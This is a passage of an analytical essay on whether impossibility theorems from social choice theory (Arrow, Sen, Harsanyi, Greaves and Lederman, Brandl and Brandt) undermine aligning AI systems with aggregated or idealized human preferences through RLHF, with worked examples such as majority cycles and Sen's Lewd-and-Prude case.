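How often cycles occur depends on how people's rankings are distributed. Liu and colleagues use the Luce model, in which every response i has a positive weight λᵢ. Each rater's ranking is a random draw that fills one place at a time, starting at the top, and each remaining response has a chance of taking the next place in proportion to its weight. If the weights lie between two fixed positive bounds, then with n responses and a fixed number of raters, at least three,

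$$P(\text{cycle})\ \ge\ 1-c_1e^{-c_2n}$$

where the positive constants c₁ and c₂ depend on the number of raters and the bounds. As responses are added, the chance of avoiding a cycle shrinks exponentially. Liu and colleagues conclude that reward-based methods can't fully align a model with human preferences.

If there are three raters and all rankings are equally likely, three responses form a cycle in 12 of 216 cases, or 5.6 percent. When a longer list is divided into separate groups of three, each group has an independent 5.6 percent chance of a cycle. The chance of at least one cycle is therefore at least about 44 percent with 30 responses and 99.7 percent with 300. Unequal weights make the chance for each group smaller, but it stays above some fixed level.

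The theorem does not depend on rater error. Every rater has a complete, strict ranking, and Liu and colleagues note that the result holds even for perfectly rational raters. It would also apply to idealized orderings if they were distributed according to the Luce model. But its conclusion would mean much less for a whole population than for a few raters, because the theorem fixes the number of raters while the list of responses grows.

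Under the Luce model, each response has a weight λ, and the chance that a rater prefers a to b is λₐ/(λₐ + λ_b). This is the Bradley-Terry formula with the logarithms of the weights as scores. In a large enough population, the majority almost certainly favours the response with the higher weight in any pair. If three responses have weights 3, 2 and 1, three raters produce a cycle about 3.3 percent of the time, but with a thousand raters the chance is practically zero. With eight billion people, the response with the higher weight is virtually certain to win even if the weights differ by only 1 percent. Cycles would occur only among nearly tied options, whose weights differ by roughly one part in ten thousand or less.

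The exception is when all rankings have equal weight, which social choice theorists call the impartial culture. Either option in a pair is then equally likely to win, so cycles don't disappear as the population grows. With three options, the chance of a cycle rises to about 9 percent. List and colleagues point out that cycles can be much rarer when rankings aren't all equally likely, and such distributions may be more realistic.

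Idealized orderings would probably be correlated, because people reason from the same facts and arguments. This could make cycles less or more likely. If most people come to judge the options along one dimension, cycles become rare. But if reflection sorts humanity into three equally large schools of thought, and everyone within a school shares an ordering, eight billion people would count as three raters under majority rule. Liu and colleagues' theorem would then be as serious a problem as before if the schools' orderings were independent draws from the Luce model.

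Schools of thought would not rank options at random, but rankings made for good reasons can also produce a cycle. Suppose one school cares most about liberty, another about equality and a third about nature, and they all agree on how three possible constitutions compare on each value.

| School's main value | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberty | A | B | C |
| Equality | B | C | A |
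| Nature | C | A | B |

If each school ranks the constitutions by its main value, the majority preferences form a cycle. These orderings are strongly correlated within each school, and more information about the constitutions would not change them.

A cycle among some of the options may not matter when only one has to be chosen. In one of Liu and colleagues' examples, three responses form a cycle but a fourth beats each of them by majority, so the choice is clear. They also prove that, under their model, an option that beats all the others becomes increasingly unlikely as the list grows, though much more slowly than cycles become likely. For three raters, the probability that such an option exists falls roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of options.

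### One true profile

The second objection predates RLHF. In 1938 Abram Bergson proposed that economists use a social welfare function, a ranking of possible states of society that respects unanimous preferences and otherwise reflects any ethical view one likes. Paul Samuelson later developed the idea. According to *The Death of Welfare Economics*, a history of the controversy, Arrow maintained from the start that his theorem had devastating consequences for this function.

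Ian Little disagreed in 1952, arguing that if people's tastes changed, we would have "a new world and a new order", and we need not require any particular relation between the old order and the new one. Samuelson added in 1967 that Bergson needs only one of the 2,197 possible profiles for three people and three options. Arrow's independence condition compares the collective rankings of two profiles, so it has no effect if there is only one.

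This seems to fit idealized orderings even better than it fits economics. Tastes change from year to year, but a specified process of reflection applied to actual people yields one profile (assuming each person has a single endpoint). Suppose it is the profile from Mishra's example, in which 30 percent of people rank three outputs 1, 2, 3, 45 percent rank them 2, 3, 1, and 25 percent rank them 3, 1, 2. Someone could declare that the collective ranking is 2, 1, 3. This ranking is complete and transitive, it doesn't contradict any unanimous preference, and it differs from everyone's own ordering, so nobody is a dictator. With only one profile, independence places no constraint on the ranking.

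By the same standard, everyone in the 45 percent bloc would count as a dictator under the ranking 2, 3, 1, which both the Borda count and ranked pairs select, even though these people may only happen to be on the winning side.

Fleurbaey and Mongin (2005), in *The news of the death of welfare economics is greatly exaggerated*, call the question of how many profiles there are a red herring. They follow Amartya Sen, who pointed out that Samuelson allowed the one profile to be any profile. Samuelson therefore had a ranking in mind for every profile and denied only that the rankings for different profiles must be related, so he accepted an unrestricted domain but had to reject independence. On this reading, the objection gives idealized orderings no new escape from Arrow's theorem. It depends on whether independence is worth requiring, and Arrow's main reasons for requiring it are weak when somebody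 can compute everyone's complete ordering.

### Impossibility within a single profile

In 1976 Robert Parks, and independently Murray Kemp and Yew-Kwang Ng, answered Samuelson with theorems that need only one profile. They replaced independence with neutrality, a condition on different pairs of options within the same profile. If everyone ranks x against y the same way they rank z against w, the collective ranking must also treat the two pairs alike.

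Neutrality has some appeal. The declared ranking 2, 1, 3 puts output 2 above output 1, which only the 45 percent bloc wants. But it also puts 1 above 3, although that bloc and another 25 percent of people want the opposite. It seems arbitrary for a group to prevail on one pair but be overruled on another where more people agree with it. Strictly speaking, this example violates a slightly stronger condition than neutrality, which Feldman and Serrano call neutrality/monotonicity, under which a preference must prevail if it has at least as much support as one that prevails.

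For two people, Feldman and Serrano give a very short proof that neutrality leads to a dictator. They use a stronger Pareto condition, under which x must rank above y if one person prefers x and nobody prefers y. Suppose the first person ranks three options x, y, z, and the second ranks them z, x, y. Both prefer x to y, so the collective ranking puts x above y. There are then three possibilities for x and z:

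- If x ranks above z, the first person prevails on a pair where the two disagree. By neutrality, she prevails on every such pair, so she is a dictator.
- If z ranks above x, the second person is a dictator for the same reason.
- If x and z are tied, z must rank above y, because x does. The second person then prevails over the first on y and z, so he is a dictator.

The Borda count avoids a dictator here by violating neutrality. It ranks x first, z second and y third, so it sides with the first person on x versus z and with the second on y versus z. It puts x first because x is one person's favourite and the other's second choice, information that a neutral rule can't use.

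A single-profile theorem also needs an assumption about how diverse the preferences in the profile are. Parks and Robert Pollak, who restated the theorem in 1979, assumed roughly that every possible pattern of disagreement over three options occurs somewhere in the profile. Parks estimated that this requires at least 3ⁿ options for n people, which is 27 for three people and a number with nearly four billion digits for eight billion people.

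Feldman and Serrano show that much less diversity is enough, though some is still necessary. Their theorem for any number of people assumes neutrality/monotonicity. It also requires that, for every group of two or more people who always prevail when they agree, the profile contains three options over which the group splits in the way Arrow's proof requires. They illustrate the difference with three people who rank four options.

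| Person | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | a | b | c | d |
| Second | c | a | b | d |
| Third | a | c | d | b |

Majority rule gives the ranking a, c, b, d, and nobody is a dictator. If the third person swaps a and b, making her ordering b, c, d, a, the majorities form a cycle over a, b and c. The assumption in the single-profile theorems, unlike Arrow's condition of unrestricted domain, concerns the disagreements people actually have. If reflection narrows those disagreements, it could also make the theorems inapplicable.

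Samuelson objected mainly to neutrality, which he called "monstrously" unreasonable. He imagined dividing a hundred chocolates between two people who each want as many as possible. If the first person has all of them, many of us would think it better to give one to the second. But then the second person's preference prevails over the first's in a choice between two divisions, so by neutrality it must prevail whenever they disagree, and the best division gives her all hundred.

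Feldman and Serrano reply that society could treat the first transfer as neither better nor worse. Neutrality would then make every division equally good, including an even split and one where a single person gets everything. They also note that neutrality holds for majority voting and for any other procedure that only counts who prefers what. This shows that the condition is common, but it doesn't answer Samuelson's point that we may judge two divisions differently because of what each person gets.

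Idealized orderings might make his example less troubling. They rank outcomes on whatever grounds people care about, so after reflection both people might prefer an even split, and a neutral rule would then select it. But if either still wanted everything, a neutral rule could not take the unfairness into account, even though the system would have an exact count of each person's chocolates.

Anyone who rejects neutrality for this reason has to reconsider independence too. The first step of Arrow's proof, which extends a group's power from one pair to every pair, is a form of neutrality. Arrow derived it from his conditions, whereas Kemp and Ng assumed it. Fleurbaey and Mongin criticize Samuelson for attacking neutrality while praising independence.

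They also point to a criterion by Elisha Pazner and David Schmeidler that avoids dictatorship without adding up utilities. For each person, we find the fraction of the total supply that she would like as much as her own share. One division is better than another if its lowest fraction is higher. If two people divide a hundred chocolates, the lowest fraction is zero when one person has them all and one half when they share equally, so the even split is better. Like the test for envy, the criterion violates independence, because with several kinds of goods it depends on how people rank their shares against bundles that nobody is offering them. It is harder to apply to outcomes that aren't divisions of goods, such as different kinds of society.

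### Uncertainty about the true profile

Even if only one true profile exists, a designer may not know which it is, and she then needs a rule that covers every profile she considers possible. This set may be much narrower than Arrow's unrestricted domain, but it will probably include some profiles with majority cycles, since neither the deliberative polls nor the theorems about cycles give her grounds to exclude them.

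Uncertainty also strengthens the practical case for independence, because a rule that satisfies it can rank a and b even if the designer doesn't know what people would think of c. With the Borda count, she also has to estimate where people would rank c. In Mishra's profile, output 2 wins if the 45 percent bloc ranks the outputs 2, 3, 1, but output 1 wins if the bloc ranks them 2, 1, 3. If she averages the scores, weighted by how likely she thinks each ordering is, output 2 stays ahead unless the second ordering is more than about 78 percent likely. She can still make a decision, but an error about where the bloc ranks output 3 could change it.

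A designer who thinks cycles are unlikely could also use ranked pairs. It agrees with the majority on every pair when there is no cycle, so it can violate independence only when at least one of the profiles being compared contains a cycle. If she is 95 percent confident that the true profile has no cycle, she can be equally confident that no majority will be overruled. She has to accept in advance that if there is a cycle, the ranking of two outcomes may depend on what people think of a third.

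## Strength of preference and comparison between people

The Borda count and ranked pairs avoid a dictator by letting people's views of a third option affect the ranking of two others. Idealized orderings can supply comparisons of preference strength within one person, but Arrow's theorem still holds if that is all they add. With only these comparisons, we might know that Ann's preference for a over b is twice as strong as her own preference for b over c, but not that it is twice as strong as her neighbour's preference for b over a. A common reply to Arrow misses this distinction when it claims that we would not need compromises like the Borda count if we knew how strongly people felt. lukeprog hoped that an AI could read these strengths from people's brains, and that Arrow's theorem would then no longer apply.

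### A scale from lotteries

In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed how to derive a person's utilities from the way she ranks lotteries. Their method assigns 1 to her best outcome and 0 to her worst. The utility of any other outcome x is the probability p at which she is indifferent between getting x for certain and a lottery that yields the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise.

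This works if her preferences satisfy the four axioms that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list. She can rank any two lotteries, and her ranking is transitive. Her preferences change continuously with the probabilities, which means no outcome is so terrible that she would refuse even the tiniest risk of it. And her preference between two lotteries stays the same if we add the same chance of some third outcome to both. (Economists call this last axiom independence too, but it is unrelated to Arrow's condition.) If her preferences satisfy all four axioms, she ranks lotteries by expected utility, the average of the outcomes' utilities weighted by their probabilities.

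The 0 and the 1 are arbitrary, like the zero point and the size of a degree on a thermometer. Multiplying all her utilities by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, doesn't change her ranking of lotteries. But the ratios between differences in utility carry information. If x has a utility of 0.6, the step from her worst outcome to x is 1.5 times as large as the step from x to her best. An idealized ordering that covers lotteries is therefore already cardinal, without any measurements of her brain.

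Researchers disagree about whether these ratios measure strength of preference. A cautious person might turn down the gamble until p reached 0.8, even if she considered x only slightly better than halfway between worst and best. Brandl and Brandt (2017), in *Arrovian Aggregation of Convex Preferences*, note that von Neumann and Morgenstern themselves warned against cardinal interpretations of their theory. But people's willingness to gamble matters in its own right when an AI system has to choose between risky plans.

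### Why a private scale doesn't help

Suppose one person assigns a utility of 1 to a and 0 to b, while another assigns 0 to a and 0.6 to b. Option a has the higher total, 1 to 0.6. If we double all of the second person's utilities, b has the higher total, 1.2 to 1, even though she still ranks every outcome and every lottery as before. Wei Dai had this problem in mind when he told lukeprog that infinitely many utility functions represent each person equally well.

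Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that the problem extends beyond sums. He considered rules that take a utility function from each person, and required that the collective ranking stay the same when we rescale or shift any one person's utilities. This treats utilities as cardinal but not comparable between people. Independence now means that the collective ranking of a and b depends only on people's utilities for those two options. No rule can meet these two requirements together with Arrow's other conditions.

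The reason is that two numbers on an arbitrary scale show only which is larger. Multiplying the second person's utilities by 5 and adding 2 turns 0 and 0.6 into 2 and 5, and other adjustments would produce any other pair in the same order. So if each person orders a and b the same way in two profiles, we can rescale each person's utilities in one profile until the numbers for a and b match those in the other. Rescaling can't affect the collective ranking, and by independence the rule must rank a and b the same way in any two profiles where their numbers match. The rule therefore depends only on people's orderings, and Arrow's theorem applies.

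To measure how strongly someone prefers b to a, we need a third option for comparison, so that we can say, for example, that b is 60 percent of the way from a to c. But under independence, we can't use c to rank a and b. If we give up independence, we can use strengths of preference, but Arrow's theorem then no longer applies even if we use only orderings.

Sen allowed every possible assignment of utilities, whereas utilities for lotteries must follow the expected-utility formula. According to Brandl and Brandt, Philippe Mongin showed in 1994 that Sen's result still holds under this restriction. In 1977, Ehud Kalai and David Schmeidler had also weakened independence. Their version lets a rule use all of people's preferences among lotteries over a set of options to rank those lotteries, so with three options it can take ratios into account. They found that there is still a dictator if there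 are at least four options and the collective ranking must also satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms. Samuelson had conjectured this in 1967.

### What has to be comparable

Sen's framework also shows which comparisons between people would be enough. This table follows the account in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

| What we know beyond each person's ordering | A rule that meets all of Arrow's conditions |
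|---|---|
| Nothing | None |
| Strength of preference within each person | None |
| Who is better off than whom | Maximin: choose the outcome whose worst-off person is best off |
| How one person's gain compares with another's loss | Choose the outcome with the highest total utility |
| Who is above or below a common threshold | Choose the outcome with the fewest people below it, and let one fixed person break ties |

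Maximin requires only comparisons of who is worse off, such as whether Ann in one outcome is worse off than Bob in another, and not the strength of anyone's preferences. Arrow's framework lacks these comparisons between people. Strength of preference is neither necessary nor sufficient to escape his theorem.

Measuring everyone's preferences on a common scale would not determine how to combine them. Suppose one outcome gives one person 1 and another 0.1, while an alternative gives each of them 0.5. The first has the higher total, and the second is better for the worst-off person. In 1978, Robert Deschamps and Louis Gevers assumed that both levels and differences can be compared between people. They added conditions such as equal treatment of people and a requirement that the person who is best off under either option doesn't always get her way. Apart from how they break ties, the only rules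 that met all the conditions were the sum and a refined version of maximin. Choosing between these is a question of fairness, and people could still disagree about it after reflection.

### Harsanyi's weights

John Harsanyi's theorem of 1955, which Qiaochu_Yuan thought more relevant to idealized values than Arrow's, seems to lead directly to the sum. It assumes that every person's preferences over lotteries satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, that the collective preferences do too, and that the collective respects unanimous preferences between lotteries. Collective utility must then be a weighted sum of individual utilities:

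$$W(x)=w_1u_1(x)+w_2u_2(x)+\dots+w_nu_n(x)$$

This rules out maximin and any preference for fair procedures for their own sake. If two patients need the same organ and giving it to either would be equally good, tossing a coin is no better than picking one of them, although many people would think it fairer.

However, the theorem doesn't determine the weights. In the example with two people, a wins if w₁ is greater than 0.6w₂. So a wins with equal weights, but b wins if we double the second person's weight, just as it did when we doubled her scale. The weights set the exchange rate between people's utilities, so choosing them is the same problem as finding a common scale. The theorem also considers one profile at a time, so the weights may vary with people's preferences, as Brandl and Brandt point out. Greaves and Lederman (2016) say in *Aggregating extended preferences* that versions connecting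 different profiles rely on a condition similar to Arrow's independence.

### Equal ranges and equal variances

A direct way to set everyone's utility scale is to assign 0 to their worst outcome and 1 to their best, then add up the utilities. Economists call this rule relative utilitarianism. It defeats roystgnr's self-modifier, because rescaling cancels the effect of multiplying all her utilities by a hundred. But an example from Brandl and Brandt shows that the rule violates independence.

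| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person, before | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| First person, after | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Second person, throughout | 0.33 | 1 | 0 |
| Total before | 1.33 | 1 | 0 |
| Total after | 1.33 | 1.5 | 0 |

The first person prefers a to b throughout. Her only change is that she now thinks b is better than c, and this makes b overtake a. Equalizing the variances of people's utilities instead of their ranges doesn't prevent the reversal. If we divide each person's utilities by their standard deviation, the first person's preference for a over b falls from 2.12 to 1.22, while the second person's opposite preference is 1.60.

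As with the Borda count, violating independence is not a decisive objection here. Amrita Dhillon and Jean-François Mertens derived relative utilitarianism in 1999 from a weaker condition. Roughly, the rule may disregard an unavailable option only if everyone considers it exactly as good as some available option or lottery. Someone who accepts a normalization can also compute average utility from people's orderings of lotteries, which avoids the losses known as distortion.

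A more serious worry is that normalization assumes an answer to who has more at stake. Greaves and Lederman imagine Kate and John choosing an ice-cream flavour, a choice that matters far more to Kate. If the scales cover only the flavours on offer, Kate and John have the same amount at stake by definition. If the scales cover every conceivable outcome, this problem may disappear, but it is unclear which outcomes count as conceivable, and the answer can matter a great deal. Suppose someone prefers a to b but would accept at most a one-in-a-thousand risk of some remote horror to get a instead of b. If the horror is her worst outcome, the difference between a and b takes up at most about a thousandth of her scale. If the same difference takes up a tenth of the scale for someone with a less vivid worst case, that person would outweigh a hundred people like her.

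Equal scales can also seem unfair to people with modest wishes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy contrasts someone who is content with cheap food with someone whom only caviar satisfies. Even when both have what they most want, it isn't obvious that the first is as well off as the second. Money would provide a common unit, as in Whitfill and Slocum's data on what raters would pay, but a dollar matters more to a poor person than to a rich one.

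### Preferences about being someone else

Harsanyi also suggested that the comparisons could come from people's own extended preferences, which are preferences about being a particular person in a particular situation. For example, Agnes might prefer being herself and eating meat to being Brandon and eating meat. One person's ordering of such possibilities can compare the lives of any two people, and it would presumably rank Queen Victoria's life above an average Roman slave's. If the ordering also covered lotteries, it would compare different people's gains and losses. Harsanyi thought that everyone has the same extended preferences. If so, their shared ordering would be the common scale.

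More recent authors accept that extended preferences differ from person to person, so they have to be combined. Greaves and Lederman show that this brings back a problem like Arrow's. Their inputs are the rational versions of people's preferences, so their result applies directly to idealized orderings. They first consider a rule by Matthew Adler, which counts one life as at least as good as another only if everyone's preferences agree. If a single well-informed person thought education made a life worse, the rule could not rank a life with more education above an otherwise similar life with less, and in a country with many people, hardly any two lives would be comparable.

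Their Spinelessness Theorem shows that many other rules have the same defect. It has these premises:

- Every life is at least as good as itself.
- If everyone prefers one life to another, it is better.
- If x is better than y and y is better than z, then x is better than z.
- The ranking of two lives depends only on people's preferences between those two.
- The rule treats everybody alike.
- The lives in question are ones over which people's preferences could differ widely: for any four of these lives, any combination of orderings could occur.

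It follows that everyone has a veto over every pair of these lives. If even one person prefers x to y, then y can't be better than x. The theorem doesn't require the ranking to be complete, and it allows for some orderings that no rational person could have. The proof builds on Weymark's result about oligarchies.

Annie's preferences may reasonably count for more than Ben's when we compare two lives that Annie could lead. The premise that people are treated alike requires only that Ben's preferences have the same special role when we compare lives that he could lead.

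Greaves and Lederman consider three ways to avoid the impossibility result. The first is to deny that preferences vary enough, since there is only one actual profile, but we would still need to know which comparisons would hold if people's preferences were different. Fleurbaey and Mongin reply to Samuelson on the same grounds. The second is to give up the transitivity of "better than" and forbid only cycles, which Greaves and Lederman find possible but deeply unattractive. The third, which they recommend, is to give up independence, because they know of no positive argument for it in this setting. The usual worry about manipulation doesn't apply, since nobody reports their preferences.

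Greaves and Lederman would not replace it with the Borda count. If an option's position in a person's ordering measured how well off she is, we could compare positions across people's ordinary orderings without asking anyone about being someone else. They think a more promising model is the Kemeny-Young rule, which picks the ranking with the fewest pairwise disagreements with people's orderings. For Mishra's three outputs, it picks 2, 3, 1, with 110 disagreements per hundred raters, compared with 140 for 1, 2, 3. This rule uses only orderings, so they suggest looking for a version that uses utilities. They don't know of one that works, and they expect the whole approach to fail for other reasons. One difficulty is how Brandon's preferences about being Agnes should relate to Agnes's preferences about her own life.

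### Arrow's conditions for lotteries

Brandl and Brandt keep independence and give up transitivity, both for individuals and for the group. They let the rule choose lotteries over options, or divide a budget among the options, and ask when it can respect unanimity and independence while treating everyone alike. If there are at least four options and preferences can vary in certain basic ways, this is possible only if people ignore how much better one option is than another when they compare lotteries. A person must prefer whichever of two lotteries is more likely to yield the option she likes better when one option is drawn from each.

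With five or more options, only one rule remains. It ranks one lottery above another if a randomly chosen person is more likely to prefer an option drawn from the first to one drawn from the second than the other way round. When each lottery contains a single option, this is majority rule. Nash learning selects the lottery that the rule ranks highest. For Mishra's three outputs, that lottery gives a 50 percent chance to output 1, 40 percent to output 2 and 10 percent to output 3.

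Strength of preference has no effect here, for much the same reason as in Sen's theorem. If only a and b are available, everyone who prefers a ranks the lotteries the same way, by the chance of getting a, so a rule that satisfies independence can't distinguish a strong preference from a weak one.

Few people would hold such preferences after reflection. Suppose someone ranks *a* slightly above *b*, and both far above human extinction. By this standard she must prefer a gamble with a 51 percent chance of *a* and a 49 percent chance of extinction to *b* for certain. Her preferences between lotteries can also be cyclic if there are four or more options. Brandl and Brandt regard transitivity as dispensable, since a best lottery exists without it. But idealized orderings have no cycles by stipulation, and Brandl and Brandt show that the impossibility returns if individuals' preferences over lotteries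 must be transitive. If people and the group both have to satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms, Arrow's conditions and equal treatment are compatible only when each person sorts the options into at most two classes, good and bad, in which case the rule is approval voting.

A designer could still apply the lottery rule to people's rankings of sure outcomes and ignore how they feel about risk, but she might then choose a lottery that everyone likes less than one of those outcomes. Suppose three people rank four options a, b, d, c; b, c, d, a; and c, a, d, b. Each person values the options, from first to last, at 1, 0.9, 0.8 and 0. The rule assigns a one-third chance to each of a, b and c, so the lottery is worth about 0.63 to each person. All three would rather have d for certain, which is worth 0.8.

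### What better information adds

Harsanyi's theorem assumes that people agree about the probabilities. Mongin proved in 1995 that if people differ in both their beliefs and their values, a collective ranking that uses one set of probabilities and one set of utilities generally can't respect all unanimous preferences unless it follows a single person's. For example, suppose the two neighbours who want a trial each value winning at 1, losing at 0 and a settlement at 0.6, and each is 90 percent sure of winning. Both prefer the trial to the settlement. But only one of them can win, so with equal weights the trial has an average utility of 0.5 whatever probability we use, which is worse than the settlement's 0.6.

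Shared information may remove this conflict. If both neighbours came to believe that the odds were even, both would prefer to settle. (People with the same evidence can still disagree if they started from different beliefs, so idealization would have to address that too.) But agreeing about the odds would not show which neighbour has more to lose. Each neighbour's preferences would still be measured on a separate scale from 0 to 1, and doubling the numbers on one scale would not change that neighbour's preferences.

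A fully informed person would also know what other people's lives are like, which could bring extended preferences closer together, as Harsanyi would expect. Greaves and Lederman doubt that rationality alone requires this convergence. Two people who both know exactly what it is like to be a monk and to be a soldier may still disagree about which life is better.

Eckersley suggested that the incomparability of different people's preferences might not apply to AI systems. He may be right if utility is a quantity, such as pleasure, that brains produce and a good enough instrument could measure on one scale. If utility only represents what a person prefers, a more capable system would have more information about each person's preferences, but there would still be no fact about how to weigh one person against another. We could instead compare people's resources or what they are able to do, which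 the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as less morally problematic. But this would add a standard of well-being that isn't part of people's preferences, and some people might reject it.

The comparison need not be exact. In the example where the sum favoured a by 1 to 0.6, a stays ahead unless one unit of the second person's utility counts for more than about 1.67 units of the first person's. Someone confident that it counts for between 0.5 and 1.5 units can choose a without knowing the exact figure. Sen explored such partial comparisons in 1970. They can settle cases where one person clearly has far more at stake, but would leave many closer cases undecided.

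### Values that one person can't compare

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues claim that one person's values may be incommensurable. Their example is someone who must choose between staying in a democratic country at severe risk of poverty and moving to one that offers material security but no political freedom. She may prefer neither option and still not be indifferent between them. If she were indifferent, a slightly higher salary in the second country should decide the choice, and it may not. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's method fails for such a person because there may be no probability at which she is exactly indifferent between an outcome and a gamble.

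Defenders of complete preferences reply that gaps in a person's preferences leave her open to exploitation. Suppose someone can't rank A and B, and A⁻ is slightly worse than A. She might swap A for B and then B for A⁻, and end up worse off than before. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite Johan Gustafsson for the most extensive version of this argument and Elliott Thornley for an answer to it. Thornley's answer is that she can avoid the loss by refusing any option worse than one she has already turned down. After giving up A, she would refuse A⁻ and keep B. If this answer works, the gaps could remain after ideal reflection, and the assumption that idealized orderings rank every pair would fail for reasons other than ignorance or confusion.

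One alternative Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention is to give each outcome a range of utilities instead of a single number. Suppose the second person's utility for b could be anything from 0.4 to 2, because she can't say how political freedom compares with security. Even if we knew the exchange rate between her utility and the first person's, the total for b could be above or below the total of 1 for a. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that people can usually weigh their values on a single scale in narrow decisions, such as buying groceries or planning a trip. Choices between whole societies are much more likely to involve values that people can't compare in this way.

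## Sen's theorem on personal rights and unanimity

With a common scale for people's utilities, some rules meet all of Arrow's conditions, but Amartya Sen's theorem on personal rights holds even with such a scale. *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (Sen, 1970) starts from the idea that some choices should be left to the individual. If you want pink walls, you should get them even if most of your neighbours would prefer yours to be white. Sen proved that no rule that accepts every profile can guarantee such a right to at least two people and also respect every unanimous preference.

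The options in Sen's theorem are complete descriptions of society, so two of them can differ in a single private detail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of whether someone sleeps on their left or right side. A person has a right over such a pair if the collective ranking of the two follows her preference, whatever anybody else wants. Sen's condition, minimal liberalism, requires only that at least two people each have a right over at least one pair.

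### One book and two readers

Sen illustrated the conflict with two men, Lewd and Prude, and a copy of D. H. Lawrence's sexually explicit novel *Lady Chatterley's Lover*.

| Person | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |

Lewd would enjoy reading the book, but he would enjoy making Prude read it even more. Prude would prefer that nobody read it, but he would rather read it himself than let Lewd read it. If the choice is between Lewd reading the book and nobody reading it, Lewd should decide, so "Lewd reads it" ranks above "nobody reads it". By the same reasoning, Prude's right puts "nobody reads it" above "Prude reads it". But both men prefer Prude reading it to Lewd reading it, so the Pareto condition puts "Prude reads it" above "Lewd reads it", which completes a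 cycle. Whichever option a system chose, it would violate one man's right or overrule a preference both men share.

A cycle can also arise when the two rights have no option in common. Suppose one person has a right over a and b, and another has a right over c and d. If the first ranks the options d, a, b, c and the second ranks them b, c, d, a, their rights put a above b and c above d. Both also prefer b to c and d to a, which completes the cycle. If both people have a right over the same pair, their rights conflict whenever they disagree about it.

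All the verdicts in Sen's proof concern one profile, so the proof doesn't need independence, which Arrow's proof uses to carry verdicts from one profile to another. Sen's proof also requires the collective ranking only to be free of cycles, not transitive, because rights and unanimity directly supply every link in the cycle that the proof constructs.

The usual ways around Arrow's theorem therefore don't work here. The Borda count gives up independence, but it ranks "Prude reads it" first, "nobody reads it" second and "Lewd reads it" last, which overrides both men's rights. Measuring everyone's utility on a common scale doesn't remove the conflict, because a right must prevail however strongly others feel. Samuelson's point that only one profile exists doesn't help if that profile contains the pattern of preferences that creates the conflict.

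### Mishra's three statements

Mishra, who also applies Arrow's theorem to RLHF, concludes from Sen's theorem that universal alignment by human feedback is impossible. His example replaces the book with three statements that a chatbot might make about a political party. Output 1 calls the party fascist, output 2 denies it, and output 3 describes the party's agenda as too complicated for either label. Rater A ranks the outputs 3, 1, 2, and rater B ranks them 2, 3, 1. A has a right over outputs 1 and 3, and B has a right over 2 and 3. (Mishra's text names B in both cases, but the argument needs one right for each rater.)

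These rankings don't produce a conflict. A's right puts output 3 above output 1, and B's right puts 2 above 3. The raters agree only in preferring 3 to 1, which A's right already requires. The order 2, 3, 1 meets all these requirements, so the system can choose output 2.

If B instead ranks the outputs 1, 2, 3, we get the intended cycle. The rights still put 3 above 1 and 2 above 3, but now both raters prefer 1 to 2. This is Sen's example, with A as Prude and B as Lewd.

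Mishra's slip doesn't affect the theorem, because a conflict in one profile is enough to prove it. Two raters can rank three outputs in 36 ways without ties. With these two rights, only two of the 36 profiles cause a conflict, the corrected one and the one that reverses both raters' rankings. But a rule that accepts every profile must handle those two as well.

But Mishra also infers that any AI agent trained by RLHF will be misaligned with every user in some respect, and this doesn't follow. In the other 34 profiles, a system can respect both rights and every unanimous preference. Even in the two difficult ones, it can respect both rights if it overrules the raters' shared preference. The theorem rules out a guarantee of both things at once, which is compatible with a guarantee that every user's rights come first. (Rights can also clash without any help from unanimity, as Allan Gibbard pointed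 out in 1974. One neighbour may want her walls to match the other's while he wants his to be different.)

### Different answers for different users

Mishra defines a right as covering options that differ only in something private to one person. What a chatbot tells everybody about a political party is hardly private to rater A, although what it tells A may be. If the chatbot can give each user a different answer, A can get output 3 and B can get output 1, their respective favourites. Mishra similarly recommends a family of models that each serve a particular group or task.

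Separate answers remove the conflict if people care only about their own private matters. Every verdict that follows from a right or from unanimity then benefits at least one person and harms nobody. A series of such improvements can't lead back to where it started, so the verdicts can't form a cycle.

The conflict can return if people care about what the chatbot tells others. Suppose two users each gain 1 if their own chatbot shares their politics, but lose 2 if the other user's chatbot shares that user's politics.

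| Who has a partisan chatbot | Value to first user | Value to second user |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Only the first | 1 | −2 |
| Both | −1 | −1 |
| Only the second | −2 | 1 |

"Only the first" ranks above "neither" because the first user has a right over her own chatbot. "Both" ranks above "only the first" because the second user has the same right over his. But each user prefers "neither" to "both", so the rankings form a cycle. Mishra's conclusion still holds for systems that adapt to each user, but only when people have strong enough preferences about each other's answers.

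In a large population, those preferences can be very weak. Suppose each of a million people values their own partisan chatbot at 1 and loses only 0.000002 for each other person who has one. Everybody would then rather have no partisan chatbots at all than a million of them, although each person would still choose one. (With effects on this scale, one could argue that the choice is no longer private.)

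However, the Pareto condition applies only if everyone shares the preference. A single person who doesn't mind what others have would prefer a million partisan chatbots to none, which would prevent the conflict. Under the stronger Pareto condition that Feldman and Serrano use, indifferent people would not prevent the conflict, but one person with the opposite preference still would.

### Would reflection make people more tolerant?

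Sen's theorem applies to idealized orderings if, after reflection, people would still have the relevant kind of preferences about other people's private matters. Such preferences count because an idealized ordering isn't limited to the person's own good. The theorem doesn't depend on noise, sampling, misreporting or the form of a reward model.

Some of these conflicts would probably disappear. Crooked Timber's *Lewd and Prude* (2009) quotes a passage in which Prude prefers to read the book himself because he thinks this is less dangerous. If full information showed that the book was harmless, he would have no reason to read it in Lewd's place. He could still object to Lewd reading it, ranking "nobody reads it" first, "Lewd reads it" second and "Prude reads it" last. The two men would then no longer agree that Prude should read it, and the system could respect both men's rights by giving the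 book to Lewd.

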